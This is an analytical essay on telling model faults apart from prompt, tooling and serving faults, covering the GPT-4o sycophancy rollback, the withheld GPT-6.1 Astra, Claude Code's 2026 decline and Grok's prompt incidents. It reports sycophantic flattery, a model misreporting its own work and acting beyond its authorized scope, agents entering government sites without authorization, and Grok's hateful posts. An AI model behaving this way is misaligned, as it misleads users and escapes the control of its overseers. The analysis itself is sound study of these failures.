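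An instruction to match the user's tone could cause trouble even in a well-trained model. A user excited about a bad plan gets excitement back, and a frightened user may get fear. The effect could be stronger in a model that had just been trained to seek approval, because the instruction would elicit more of the behavior that training had rewarded.

The periods therefore differ in more than one way:

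| Period | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Previous version | Not disclosed |
| April 24 to late April 27 | Updated version | Launch prompt |
| Late April 27 to April 28 | Updated version | Patched prompt |
| April 28 to about April 29 | Users moving from the updated version to the previous one | Patched prompt, presumably |
| After the rollback | Previous version | Revised prompt, according to Pliny |

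Pliny dates his second prompt to after the rollback. It could be the text that OpenAI put in on Sunday night or a later edit. Either way, the rollback didn't return ChatGPT to its state of April 23, because OpenAI restored the previous weights but not the prompt that McLaughlin complained about.

The first row matters most. If the instruction to match the user's vibe was already in the prompt before April 24, it can't explain the sudden change by itself, because it was there when people were complaining less. ChatGPT would also have passed through all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new prompts in under a week. OpenAI would have accidentally run the two-by-two comparison an outside researcher would want, on hundreds of millions of people. If the instruction instead arrived with the update, as McLaughlin's wording suggests, then the weights and prompt changed together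 on April 24, and nobody outside OpenAI can say what the new weights would have done without the instruction.

The order of the repairs affects how much of the improvement each one appears to cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the launch prompt was the old prompt, and that 10 percent of answers contained unearned praise before the update, 40 percent after it, 20 percent once OpenAI had patched the prompt, and 6 percent after the rollback. The patch removed 20 points and the rollback 14, so the prompt looks like the bigger cause. But if OpenAI had restored the old weights first, without changing the prompt, the rate would have fallen from 40 to 10 percent, and the weights would have appeared to account for 30 of the 34 points.

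Two facts favor the weights over the prompt as the main cause. OpenAI knew of both explanations and attributed the episode mainly to training. It also went ahead with a full rollback within a day of patching the prompt, which would be odd if the patch had solved the problem. But with angry users and only one night of data, OpenAI may have rolled the model back without waiting to find out whether the patch had worked. OpenAI describes the patch as an attempt to mitigate "much of the negative impact," but it doesn't report how much the patch achieved.

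OpenAI has the data to better measure how the new weights affected sycophancy. The A/B test before launch had a concurrent control, because a small group of users had the new model while others kept the old one. The rollout and rollback also provided concurrent controls, since for some hours each version received part of the traffic. OpenAI could use one fixed grader to score conversations with both versions for sycophancy. It would be better still to send the same messages to both sets of weights under both prompts. OpenAI's postmortem contains no sycophancy figures for either version, so the size of the weights' effect remains unknown, though there probably was one.

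### What the rollback restored

Reversing an update gives the most convincing evidence of its effect if the model's behavior was fine before the update, and there are reasons to doubt that it was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, initially blamed the "last couple" of GPT-4o updates for the model's personality, but the rollback withdrew only the latest. If he was right, the restored version still had the problems introduced by the earlier update.

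The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from November 2025, reports that one of the first warning signs came in March, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The senders wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. The April update can't have caused these emails, because it didn't begin rolling out until April 24.

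The emails don't prove that the March model was unusually sycophantic, because more people using ChatGPT for longer conversations would produce more such emails even if the model had stayed the same. But they suggest that the rollback may have taken ChatGPT from very sycophantic to somewhat sycophantic. The restored model may have attracted fewer complaints mostly because its sycophancy was harder to notice. OpenAI describes that model only as the "previous" or "an earlier" version, with "more balanced" behavior, so an outsider can't check whether it was the one in service when the emails arrived.

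User reports from later in the year don't settle the matter. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, written between July and December 2025. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as far too agreeable, which is roughly the reverse of OpenAI's account. That user may have misremembered the dates, been thinking of early April, or noticed a real relapse. The researchers found posts by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, so their collection can't show whether such complaints were becoming more or less common.

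Nine or ten days after the rollback finished, Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asked whether the sycophancy had really been fixed, a question OpenAI's statements left open (*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, sjadler, 2025). He had already told Goldman that instructing a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious." We would therefore expect complaints to fall even if the model had only become more subtly sycophantic. Sanmi Koyejo, who studies trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully dealing with sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

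According to Georgetown Law, by late July OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not helped outsiders verify them. The reversal shows at most that the weights and prompt released on April 24 and 25 together made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Explaining the sycophancy that existed before the update requires looking at how OpenAI was choosing its models.

### Why the update passed its tests

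Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are automated tests on stored questions. The results generally looked good, including those on behavior, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who talk with each candidate model said this one "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. None of these testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

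Willison thought the biggest mistake was releasing the update despite testers' unease, and OpenAI agrees that this was the wrong call. It is hard to judge how bad the call was at the time because OpenAI doesn't disclose how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. Ignoring their unease was reckless if this had rarely happened, but if it had happened every time, their unease carried little information.

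OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. But OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs ratings, and a model that has learned to get a thumbs-up by flattering people will do well in a test that counts thumbs-ups. The tests therefore partly measured whether the training had worked, and they could not show whether it had the right goal.

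Short tests also miss reactions that take time to develop. Goldman at first liked ChatGPT's compliments on her outline ("The back-pats made me feel good, to be honest"), but then she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. In a side-by-side test on the first day, she might well have picked the flattering answer. This seems to be what OpenAI meant when it wrote that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

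Small tests can also miss rare but serious harms. Suppose that in a given week the new model seriously harmed one user in 10,000, for example by encouraging a delusion. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users, so that would be 50,000 people. But an A/B test with 10,000 users would have a 37 percent chance of including no such case, and one or two cases would barely change the averages. The new model could have been more popular with the typical user and also much more dangerous. Noshin and colleagues found that some people, particularly those dealing with trauma or isolation, actively look for affirming answers, and these people might have given the new model its best ratings.

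Before this launch, OpenAI did not test for sycophancy when deciding whether to release a model, even though its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, includes a rule against it. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and it used its deception tests mainly to track progress.

OpenAI could have built on existing tests for sycophancy. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions, one of them from Anthropic. But tests of this kind can easily miss what went wrong in April. A question about whether volcanoes make all mountains has a right answer to compare the model's response with, while a question about whether a user's startup idea is genius does not. A one-line question also doesn't resemble an hour of conversation about being a messenger from God. Adler raised the same issue in his article, asking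 what tests for sycophancy would have shown even if OpenAI had run them.

### The model did it, and so did the incentives

Some commentators see the engineering mistakes behind the update as ones a company would make if it wanted people to enjoy its product and come back. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, called the episode "far from just being a training methodology problem." Former US government technologists writing for Georgetown Law argue that AI companies have an incentive to make chatbots agreeable, and that OpenAI optimized for immediate gratification.

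They add that OpenAI had been cutting back on safety. It dissolved one of its safety teams in May 2024, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025, two weeks before the update, that the company had greatly reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing. These cuts may have contributed to the sycophancy, but the link is weak. More weeks of tests aimed at malicious users would have given the same good results. Extra time might have helped if it had let the uneasy testers work out what was wrong, but OpenAI doesn't mention in its account whether they asked for any.

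According to the New York Times investigation, OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT to appeal to more people and thereby made it riskier for some of them. The Star's reprint raises the question of whether the safer version will undermine the company's "quest for growth." In response to an earlier Times article about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had led them into delusions, OpenAI had said it was trying to reduce the ways ChatGPT might "unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior." OpenAI was denying intent, probably truthfully, but incentives can produce this result without anyone intending it, if the team collects thumbs ratings because they are plentiful, trains on them because they usually help, and launches the model that scores best.

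The reversal can't test this explanation, because OpenAI's incentives were the same before, during and after the update. OpenAI had those incentives when it released the previous version, which it regards as more balanced, so they weren't sufficient to produce the flattery of late April, though they may have been necessary. The same commercial pressure to keep users also gave OpenAI good reason to withdraw a model they were mocking.

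It is more useful to ask which changes would have prevented the flattery, and at what stage.

| Stage | Change | Would it have prevented the flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Give thumbs ratings less weight | Probably, if OpenAI's account is right |
| Review | Require the model to pass a sycophancy test | Only if the test resembled the conversations that went wrong |
| Release decision | Hold the model because testers were uneasy | Yes for users, though the weights would still have had the fault |
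| System prompt | Leave out the instruction to match the user's vibe | Perhaps in part |
| Afterward | Restore the previous weights | It removed the increase, but perhaps not what was there before |

Several of these would have worked alone, so more than one thing can be fully responsible, like the bulb and the switch in the earlier example of household lights. The model was responsible in the sense that different weights, under the same prompt, would probably have flattered people less. The incentives were responsible in the sense that a company that rewarded and measured something else would probably not have trained those weights, or would not have released them. Evidence for one claim is not evidence against the other, because the first is about which part of the running system to replace and the second is about why OpenAI built and chose that part.

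OpenAI is both the provider and the deployer of ChatGPT, so it could act at every stage in the table. An insurer that built its claims assistant on such a model could only change its prompt or switch to another model. For its immediate decisions, the insurer would be right to treat the model's weights as the source of the fault. But if it chooses the next model by how highly customers rate the conversations, it will repeat OpenAI's mistake, because customers whose claims fail will tend to prefer an assistant that tells them they have a strong case.

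### The model that OpenAI didn't release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. On September 28, 2026, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

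The most detailed account is the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), which reports that researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest with users, since it didn't always tell them the truth about what it had and hadn't done, and at staying within its authorized scope. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. GPT-6 Astra had set a fairly high standard for staying within scope, as OpenAI had reported that it did this better than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 Astra in this respect but no worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

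The two episodes are similar. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to please its users, and the model began to flatter them. OpenAI wanted its newer models to keep going when a task became difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent but also overstepped. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes remarks from the Journal in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness." OpenAI hasn't explained which part of the training caused the overstepping, so the similarity may be superficial.

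The decisions were different, though:

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Flattering and validating users | Misreporting its actions; acting without permission |
| Did a test before launch show it? | No, OpenAI had no launch test for it | Yes, the model did worse than its predecessor |
| Staff concerns | It "felt" slightly off | Specific safety concerns |
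| What favored a launch | Good test results; users liked it | Greater ability at long tasks and writing |
| Decision | Release, then withdrawal | No release |
| Who met the fault | ChatGPT's users | OpenAI's own staff |

This is real evidence that OpenAI's process had changed. In early 2025, by its own description, it didn't use its deception tests to block launches directly. In 2026, a bad result on deception helped to stop one, at a cost to the company. Deception also has a place in its later safety reports. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one on deception too. (Publishing a test is a weaker commitment than letting it stop a launch, of course.)

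The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is poor evidence on whether the incentives had changed, mainly because its faults were so different from those of the April 2025 update. People enjoy flattery, at least for a while, so the April 2025 model did well on commercial measures despite its fault. An agent that claims to have finished work it hasn't done, or that meddles with services it was never asked to touch, has no such appeal, and the businesses that pay for it would be the first to suffer. Pearl called GPT-6.1 Astra "a faulty product," and a company that cared only about revenue might also have held it back.

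OpenAI was also under unusual pressure that week. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. AI executives were to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model with a known tendency to act without permission would have been hard to defend at that meeting, whatever the company's ordinary incentives were. OpenAI may also have given up little by holding the model back. Beaumont describes the decision as a delay, while the others describe a cancellation, and OpenAI published its safety report for the next Astra model, GPT-6.2, on November 17, fifty days later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier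 model.

Stopping a model before release also removes the natural experiment. Thousands of people saw the April 2025 update misbehave and could compare it with the versions before and after. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-6.1 Astra, so the public has only the company's description of its test results. Users are better off overall, but as providers get better at catching faults before release, outsiders will have less evidence to judge them by.

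A harder test of OpenAI's incentives would be whether it releases a model that users clearly prefer and that makes them more likely to come back, but that does badly only on a sycophancy test they never see. OpenAI faced nearly that choice in April 2025, though it had no such test, and it released the model. If it now has one and has ever held back a popular model because of the results, it could show this by publishing the scores.

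## What happened when the surrounding system changed and the model did not?

In the spring of 2026, many programmers became convinced that Anthropic had made Claude worse. They were using Claude Code, a tool in which the model reads a project's files, runs commands and edits code. Anthropic eventually agreed that the tool had got worse, but said the model hadn't. OpenAI had changed both the prompt and the weights of GPT-4o, but in this case, if Anthropic's account is right, the weights stayed the same and the company made three mistakes in the software around them.

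### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, describes how the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Claude Code sends an effort level with its requests, so the new default made the same model reason less before it wrote code. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had been slightly worse but much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company reversed the change on April 7.

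A bug introduced on March 26 affected only people who resumed a Claude Code session after more than an hour away. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so it can still see why it made its first edits late in a task. The servers also keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, and drop it after a period of inactivity. Someone who returns after that has to pay for Claude to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when the user resumed the session. Instead, Claude Code deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Claude kept editing files without a record of its earlier reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances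 so fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls (when it reads a file or runs a command) and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. This made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

| Dates in 2026 | Active faults |
|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Medium effort by default |
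| March 26–April 6 | Medium effort by default; reasoning deleted after a break |
| April 7–9 | Reasoning deleted after a break |
| April 10–15 | None of the three |
| April 16–20 | Length limit |

If the timeline is right, Claude Code should have worked normally from April 10 to 15. Complaints spread widely in those days, but many described earlier experiences, and anyone who hadn't installed the April 10 version probably still had the deletion bug. Measurements of code quality from those six days would be a good test of Anthropic's account, but its postmortem contains none.

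People's exposure to the faults also varied a great deal. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions that he had left open for later, and estimated that he spent more time in such stale sessions than in new ones. Someone who started a new session for every task would not have encountered the deletion bug. If only the users who return to idle sessions find the same model forgetful, its weights are probably not the cause.

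### Why users blamed the model

Users saw answers that seemed less intelligent under the name Opus 4.6, with no sign on the screen that Claude's earlier reasoning was missing. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes a similar mistake with system prompts. People often treat behavior that comes from hidden instructions as a fixed trait of the model and adapt their own prompts to it.

Users also had a reason to suspect Anthropic of saving computing power. On March 26, the day it introduced the deletion bug, the company announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster on weekday mornings because demand was growing. About 7 percent of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before, according to VentureBeat (2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic had also shortened how long it kept some cached conversations. There were therefore at least three possible reasons why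 a programmer might run out of allowance in April. The time of day would have helped to tell them apart, since the new session limits applied only from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, while the deletion bug began after an idle hour at any time.

The suspicion about computing power may have been partly right, since lower effort, less stored reasoning and shorter answers all save it without changing the model's weights. Anthropic gives other reasons for the changes, mainly shorter waits and lower costs for users, and says it never intentionally degrades its models. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) suspected that "latency" was a convenient excuse for cutting costs. Before-and-after comparisons can't show why a company made a change.

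The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group. She analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. She also estimated that its reasoning had become much shallower. But the decline in her data began in February, before any of the three changes described in the postmortem.

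Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that part of the decline was an artifact. In February, Anthropic had stopped showing Claude's reasoning by default, so the saved files no longer contained it. An analysis of those files would find less reasoning even if Claude was doing just as much. That is a good objection to her estimate of reasoning depth, but hiding text from the user can't have caused Claude to begin editing before it had read enough.

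Cherny also pointed to February 9, when Opus 4.6 launched with "adaptive thinking," a mode in which the model decides how long to reason, so the weights and the reasoning mode changed on the same day. People who compared Claude Code in January with Claude Code in March were therefore right that the model had changed, but Anthropic had openly replaced it with a new version, which was not what most of them suspected.

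Adaptive thinking may have caused a separate problem. In another comment, bcherny reported on five bad sessions that a user had sent him. All had run at high effort, so the March 4 change couldn't be the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the specific turns where it made things up, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The postmortem doesn't list this problem. It is hard to attribute to the model or the context alone, because Anthropic chose the mode, which is part of the context, but the model's weights determined when reasoning was skipped.

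Some of the evidence that Anthropic had weakened Opus 4.6 was bad. On April 12, a post with results from a benchmark called BridgeBench showed the model's accuracy falling from 83.3 to 68.3 percent, and it spread as proof. Paul Calcraft, an independent researcher, noticed that the earlier run had used six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks in both runs, accuracy had fallen only from 87.6 to 85.4 percent, which could easily be chance.

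### What the API could rule out

The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is its statement that the API was unaffected. Claude Code and customers' own software call the same models through the API. If Anthropic had swapped in weaker weights for Opus 4.6, or compressed the old ones, customers who called Opus 4.6 directly should have had worse results too. Those customers are a concurrent control for everything Claude Code adds to the model.

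Anthropic says it could "immediately confirm" that the API, the control in this comparison, was fine, but it gives no scores for March or April. API customers use Claude for different work, so a firm that sorts emails might not notice a decline that ruins a long programming task. The comparison also assumes that requests from Claude Code and from API customers reach the same servers, and Anthropic's faults the previous summer make that assumption less safe.

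A deployer could also read "The API was unaffected" and wrongly conclude that its own product was unaffected. The faults reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other products on the same underlying software as Claude Code. If the insurer had built its claims assistant with that toolkit, the assistant could have started forgetting things in April, while a competitor that called the same model directly would have had no trouble.

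An outsider with a saved session could have run a stronger test by sending that session to Opus 4.6 through the API several times on the same day, at high and medium effort, each with and without the earlier reasoning. The weights would have been the same in every run, so any difference beyond chance would have come from the two settings. If quality had stayed poor even at high effort with the full history, the most likely causes would again have been the weights or the servers running them.

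Users tried rough versions of this themselves. A commenter in the Hacker News thread didn't know about the new default until the quality of his output "nosedived" and he lost about a day's work. He set the effort to maximum and reported no bad sessions since. His check took a few seconds and tested the right thing, but it is weak evidence alone because he expected the change to help and may have made it after an unusually bad day.

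### A prompt tuned for the next model

The length limit of April 16 is harder to interpret than the other two changes because it arrived with a new model. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, and Anthropic had started tuning Claude Code for it several weeks before its release. Every model behaves a little differently, and Anthropic says it tunes the product for each new one before release. The new weights and the new prompt therefore came out on the same day by design. This will be normal for any company that builds both the model and the product.

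A programmer who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 on April 16 got a new model and a new line in the prompt at the same time, and couldn't tell which had made a difference. In two other comparisons that week, only the prompt changed. People who stayed on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 also got the new line, because Anthropic hadn't restricted it to the model it was written for. People who had moved to Opus 4.7 kept the same model when Anthropic removed the line on April 20. If both groups found Claude Code better on April 21 than on April 19, the line's removal is the likely reason.

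Anthropic tested this more directly by ablation, removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations than it had used before the release. On one evaluation, the length limit accounted for a 3 percent drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so there is little sign that its harmful effect depended on the model.

The result is modest. Anthropic found the drop on one evaluation out of an unknown number, and anyone who runs enough evaluations will find a 3 percent drop somewhere. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared with two models. The drop's small size also explains how weeks of testing could miss it. If a model normally passes 70 percent of its tasks, a tester who gives each version a fresh set of tasks needs roughly 3,750 tasks per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 67 percent.

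Removing the line may not have restored the old prompt. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in Claude Code's prompt after the reversal. InfoQ treats this as confirmation that the length limits remained, but the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise," aren't in the line that Anthropic withdrew, so the user's finding is consistent with Anthropic having removed it. Anthropic attributes the damage to the line "in combination with other prompt changes," and doesn't say what happened to those changes.

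### Good weights on faulty servers

In August and early September 2025, Claude gave some users worse answers because of faults in the software that runs the model's weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how these faults overlapped.

On August 5, a routing error began sending some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. The error initially affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31.

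Small shares like these barely affect an average. Suppose a claims assistant wrongly denies cover in 10 percent of its answers on the right servers and in 30 percent on the wrong ones (both numbers are invented). With 0.8 percent of requests on the wrong servers, the overall rate is 10.16 percent, a rise too small to notice. Even with 16 percent, it is only 13.2 percent. But the routing was "sticky," so a person whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there for the rest of the conversation. That person would have had three times the usual rate of wrong denials, while almost everyone else would have seen no change. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

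The postmortem doesn't establish whether the long-context servers ran the same weights as the regular ones. A company can prepare a model for longer inputs by training it further or by changing only how the servers handle the text. If Anthropic trained it further, the routing error gave some users a different model under the same name, and the episode doesn't belong among cases in which the model stayed the same. If Anthropic changed only the servers, the same weights gave worse answers in a configuration meant for longer documents. Sending identical questions to both kinds of server wouldn't show which happened, because the answers would differ either way. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing a content hash of the files on each, as Replicate does.

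The other two faults clearly did not change the model's weights. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, and those servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A person who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a program the model wrote might contain an obvious syntax error.

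The remaining fault was in the step that picks the next token. Suppose the model has written "Your policy covers burst" and gives "pipes" a probability of 95 percent and "tanks" 3 percent. The serving software discards very unlikely tokens before sampling one. To do this quickly across many chips, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. The customer would then probably read that the policy covers burst tanks, although the weights had assigned "pipes" a far higher probability. An older workaround had hidden the bug until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the underlying problem. The fault depended on seemingly unrelated details, such as how many requests the server was handling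 together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Customers there asked for the same models by name, but their exposure to changes in the surrounding system differed greatly.

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Bedrock | Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% at the peak | Under 0.0004% |
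| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | None | None |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | None | None |

The peak rate of misrouting was nearly 90 times as high on Anthropic's own service as on Bedrock, and on Vertex AI misrouting affected fewer than four requests in a million. If Sonnet 4's weights had got worse everywhere, customers on all three services should have complained at about the same time, whereas a fault in the serving software should have led to complaints mainly from Anthropic's direct customers.

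The table shows only exposure, and Anthropic doesn't report complaints or answer quality by platform, so we can't compare exposure with its effects. An outsider could have measured answer quality by asking the same questions on all three platforms on August 31. With the invented rates above, the tester would have needed about 1,600 questions per platform for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in the worst hour. Each question would have needed a new session because of the sticky routing.

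The models provide a second comparison. Sonnet 4 had two of the faults and perhaps all three, so nobody can tell from the dates alone which fault caused which bad answers. Haiku 3.5 is easier to interpret because it had only the compiler fault. Anthropic rolled back the sampling code for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. If Haiku 3.5 recovered a week before Opus 3, that would be strong evidence that the sampling code was at fault, but Anthropic doesn't give the before-and-after figures.

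The repair left the system slightly different from before. Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, and warned that a few customers might need to adjust their sampling settings as a result. A customer who thought the answers still looked slightly different in October could have been right, even though the bug was gone.

### Grok's replies on X

xAI runs a bot on the social network X that answers with its Grok model when someone tags it. For a few hours on May 14, 2025, the bot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

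xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company reversed the change and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed its review process. xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts.

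The behavior itself suggested an instruction was the cause, because Grok's answers to unrelated questions all turned to one subject, starting on one particular night. New weights could in principle produce the same pattern, but then restoring the prompt wouldn't have stopped it. This doesn't necessarily explain Grok's other failures. Around the same time, Grok also questioned how many people had died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI didn't say whether the same change was responsible.

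On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler." Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI traced this to a code change at about 11 p.m. on July 7. The change added a set of old instructions to the bot's prompt, and the instructions stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off.

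The company then ran ablations and blamed three of the old lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." The other two instructed it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and be engaging. Those two would be harmless in most conversations, but in a thread full of hate speech they amount to an instruction to produce more of it.

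*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), written before xAI's statement, pointed to a different possible cause, a line xAI had added to Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The dates fit xAI's explanation better, because the published line was in place by July 6, and the worst posts came on July 8, after the old instructions had been added. On July 15, xAI also brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* mentions no second round of such posts. But the published line may still have been necessary. To find out, xAI would have had to test the old instructions without it.

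The company added that the update was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service running on Grok was affected. If so, the same weights behaved acceptably in the Grok app but not on X. But the prompt wasn't the only difference, because the bot on X also read the posts above the one that tagged it, some of which were meant to provoke it. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts."

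The weights may still have contributed, since another model given the same three lines and threads might have refused. xAI doesn't report testing another model.

### Removing a line and adding one

Ablation is the most direct test of a suspect prompt, and the insurer can do it in an afternoon. The insurer copies the prompt, removes one line, runs the same stored conversations through both versions, and counts the wrong denials from each. If the rate is lower without that line, the line was a cause under this model.

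A rate that doesn't fall is harder to interpret. Suppose the prompt has one line instructing the assistant to keep payouts low and another instructing it to interpret policies strictly, and either is enough to cause wrong denials. A tester who removed one line at a time would see no change and wrongly conclude that neither was responsible. The insurer should therefore also start from a prompt with neither line and add each one alone. Replacing a removed line with a harmless one of similar length would also be sensible, in case the model is reacting to where the text sits in the prompt rather than to what it means.

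Fixing a problem by adding a line to the prompt is much weaker evidence about its source. In July 2025, users found that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when they asked for its own. By xAI's account, which Willison quotes, the model reasoned that it had no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI responded by adding a sentence telling Grok to base its responses on independent analysis. No earlier line had told Grok to consult Musk, so the habit seems to have come from the weights combined with a search tool, and xAI used the prompt to counteract it. Similarly, if the insurer stops its wrong denials by adding "check the policy wording first," it learns very little about why they began.

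Grok 4 also showed that a faulty prompt can affect a model's behavior after the prompt is removed. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and answered with that name. xAI had deleted the July 7 instructions by then, but the posts they caused were appearing in search results. The Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) tells the model to represent the identity it already knows, "even if search results are about Grok." Someone who saw only that the name had come back after the fix might have concluded that the fault had been in the weights all along.

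### Who else could check?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies responsible. They have the logs, but they also have an interest in the result, because a bad line in a prompt is easier to fix and less embarrassing than a bad model. Anthropic's first account was incomplete in both of its cases. In August 2025, it said on its status page that a faulty software rollout had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, as Willison recorded at the time in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Its postmortem the next month described three faults lasting several weeks. In 2026, Cherny called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users before Anthropic conceded that it had been the wrong tradeoff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that some users said they felt "gaslit."

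Those concessions make the later accounts more believable, because Anthropic was admitting that a change it had defended was a mistake. They don't show that the list of faults is complete.

Outside measurements of Claude Code are mostly too rough to help. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code, counting defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. That is far more than Anthropic's 3 percent, but Anthropic's figure covers only the length limit on one evaluation. Without Kennedy's tasks and dates, nobody can tell which of the faults his team was measuring. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of tasks, Opus 4.1 in 51 percent and Sonnet 4.5 in 50 percent. These scores are poor, but they are nearly the same for three models of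 different ages, so they are not evidence of a decline that spring.

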